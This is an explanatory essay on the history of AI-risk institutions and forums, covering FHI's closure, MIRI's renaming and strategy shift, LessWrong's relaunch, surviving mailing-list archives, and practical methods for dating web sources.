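### How FHI closed

Oxford University closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Sandberg describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to, stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it, and an administrator jokingly made that number a unit called the "Oxford". The £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 came from the largest donation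 the Faculty had ever received, but FHI never spent a large part of it because of the limits on hiring.

Sandberg also blamed FHI for neglecting university politics and for misjudging, several times, how the rest of the university would take its messages. In the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a reader quoted his comparison of Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where colourful fish can hide, with FHI as a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

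Some former colleagues were harsher when Ough looked into the closure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, had written that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In one small case, FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and never cancelled it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Senior staff later discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but neither happened.

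In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to publish a message Bostrom had sent to the Extropians mailing list in 1996. In it, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the message himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it didn't consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure and that it couldn't spare the staff to manage the institute.

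The university gave no real public reason for closing FHI. In the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the researchers. In Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, it adds that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Ough sent the university detailed questions and got the same words back. The only detailed accounts therefore come from FHI's side. It would be unfair to dismiss them for that, since FHI's own people also supplied much of the evidence against the institute.

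The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) papers are easy to find because the institute left a closing page on a new website that lists its main books and papers and links to its technical reports. The page also links to copies of the old site at the Internet Archive, which stores dated captures of web pages. According to the EA Forum, not much remains at the original Oxford address. FHI lost the ability to update that site in 2022, so a capture from 2023 shows information at least a year out of date. Some papers have two titles. Bostrom and Tegmark's 2005 piece is "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?" on the closing page, but *Nature* published it as "Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?"

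### The Singularity Institute under a new name

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had agreed to change its name when Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, and it chose the new one after "much discussion and market research" (MIRI 2013). In the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one commenter was glad that the new name dropped "Singularity", which he said had "pretty much lost its meaning".

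The bigger change came in 2024, when the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. A supporter replying to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explained that if work on AI safety can't speed up, work on AI capabilities has to slow down. The supporter also wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving the problem could make the switch. By May 2026, MIRI (2026) was writing about an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, on the grounds that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

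### LessWrong's decline and relaunch

LessWrong began to decline around 2013. According to the EA Forum, this was partly because Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and Scott Alexander, formerly known as Yvain, started his own blog. By 2015 the site had a fraction of its earlier activity. A full-time team then rebuilt it and opened a public test version in September 2017. The original version ran until March 2018, which is probably why some accounts date the relaunch to 2017 and others to 2018. In June 2021 a reviewer judged that the community had recovered. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure that year and took on other projects.

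People were still publishing new work on LessWrong in 2026. The site also holds a yearly review to pick out older posts that have held up, which partly makes up for the way readers tend to give karma to whatever they enjoy at the time. Posts from 2011 are still there with their comments. The site also has Yudkowsky's essays from 2007, imported from Overcoming Bias.

### Copies of SL4, Extropians and Felicifia

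Each SL4 message has its own page on the list's website. When gwern proposed closing the list in 2011, he guessed that the site would be gone by 2030 because somebody has to keep paying for the domain. At the time, the Internet Archive's copy stopped at February 2009, but a LessWrong user soon put a fuller copy online.

Reading SL4 in bulk is awkward. In *SL4 in more legible format*, someone offered to pay for the whole archive in a single file. A programmer joined all the pages into 128 megabytes of text, which crashed one web browser and made another extremely slow. Another reader recommended a script that turns such pages back into a mailbox file.

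The old Extropians list survives in several copies, including one that Wei Dai hosts. Its successor, extropy-chat, has its own archive, which by one commenter's account starts about a year and a half after Dai's copy ends. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which a LessWrong user built with the AI model Claude, combines the two and is the easiest place to start. Readers can follow a thread, see everything one person wrote, look up forgotten abbreviations and try dead links at the Internet Archive. Its tags rely on keywords, though, so anyone looking for early arguments about extinction has to guess which words people used.

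Felicifia came closer to disappearing. Only part of Baum's original site survives, but the EA Forum links to a complete archive of the 2008 version, which Louis Francini announced in May 2020 after Felicifia had been inaccessible for months. Tomasik (2012), in *Felicifia backups*, found that the Internet Archive had captured the site only six times in 2011, the last time on 26 July, so that year's captures miss Recumbent's spreadsheet and Östman's survey, which appeared in the autumn. Carey copied the forum's database in April 2012, after a reminder from Tomasik.

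### Dates that can't be trusted

*Extropians*, an index page from one copy of the list, covers 1,633 messages. The first is apparently from July 1996 and the last from 7 February 2036, but the page itself dates from January 2003, so some senders' computer clocks were presumably wrong. The subject lines suggest that the messages are from August 2000, since they mention that year's Burning Man festival and the *Kursk*, a Russian submarine that sank that month.

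Other wrong dates are more believable. Cherwell's article on the closure of FHI came out in April 2024, but a copy saved two years later has "Wednesday 13th May 2026" at the top, because the newspaper's website displays the current date. The text of the article supports the 2024 date, since it places the scandal over Bostrom's email "15 months ago", and the scandal was in January 2023.

Reference lists have similar errors. Encyclopedia copies date one *New York Observer* article to both 2012 and 2019, perhaps because someone mistook the access date for the publication date. Even Sandberg's footnotes give 2011 as the date of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which first appeared in 2008.

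### How to check a date

A good first step in dating a page is to compare its address with its title. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* uses the institute's later name in its title and text, but its address still contains "Singularity Institute". The institute published the plan in August 2011, seventeen months before it adopted the new name. Someone also added an undated note calling the plan obsolete and pointing to the priorities for 2013.

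A web address can also settle a disagreement between sources. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's change of name to 2012, but the LessWrong thread about the change links to the original announcement, whose address contains the date 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) described a November 2012 workshop as "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop", and a writer who leaves out the words in brackets could spread the same kind of mistake by giving the institute its new name two months early.

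The next step is to look for a page history or signs of editing. Wikis usually keep every version, but blogs often don't. Yudkowsky's "About" page for LessWrong is dated 23 February 2009 but includes a note mentioning March 2018. One LessWrong user thought it was the current page and suggested updating a link, and another explained that it was the old version, "kept for the sake of not deleting old things". The page is good evidence of how karma worked at some point before the relaunch, but it can't show on its own that those rules applied in February 2009.

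A reply from the time can correct a claim or help to date it. On 16 June 1999, in *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky reacted with horror to the news that nobody had archived the early years of the Extropians list, when it was open only to paying members, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Anyone who found only that message would conclude that the early discussions were gone, but Max More answered the same day that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least two other people did too. The list was private in those years, so the messages' survival didn't make them available to the public.

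Replies also preserve parts of earlier messages. When Wei Dai answered Yudkowsky on 11 February 2003, he quoted a paragraph of Yudkowsky's message and included the day and time it was sent. If the original disappeared, researchers could still read and date that paragraph.

The last step is to find a dated capture. The address of an Internet Archive copy contains a 14-digit number giving the year, month, day and time, so 20111028193829 means 28 October 2011 at 19:38:29. Sandberg used captures like this one to trace how FHI described itself. In October 2010 it promised "careful thinking" about humanity's prospects, and a year later it called itself "the leading research centre" on big-picture questions. A capture proves only that the words were online that day, and they may already have been there for years.

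### Where the research is in 2026

According to FHI's closing page, leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres now study the subjects FHI used to study. One of the nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began as FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

Work on AI risk now appears at the main machine-learning conferences. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its Technical Governance Team had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The 2011 LessWrong post about safety culture included the complaint that such papers hardly ever reached the people building AI.

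Much of the informal discussion still takes place on LessWrong, with technical work discussed on the Alignment Forum and questions about causes and funding on the EA Forum. The successor to the Extropians' list is still running. One member who has posted since the original list says the mood has changed, partly because self-improving AI used to be hypothetical and people can now point to examples that at least technically qualify.
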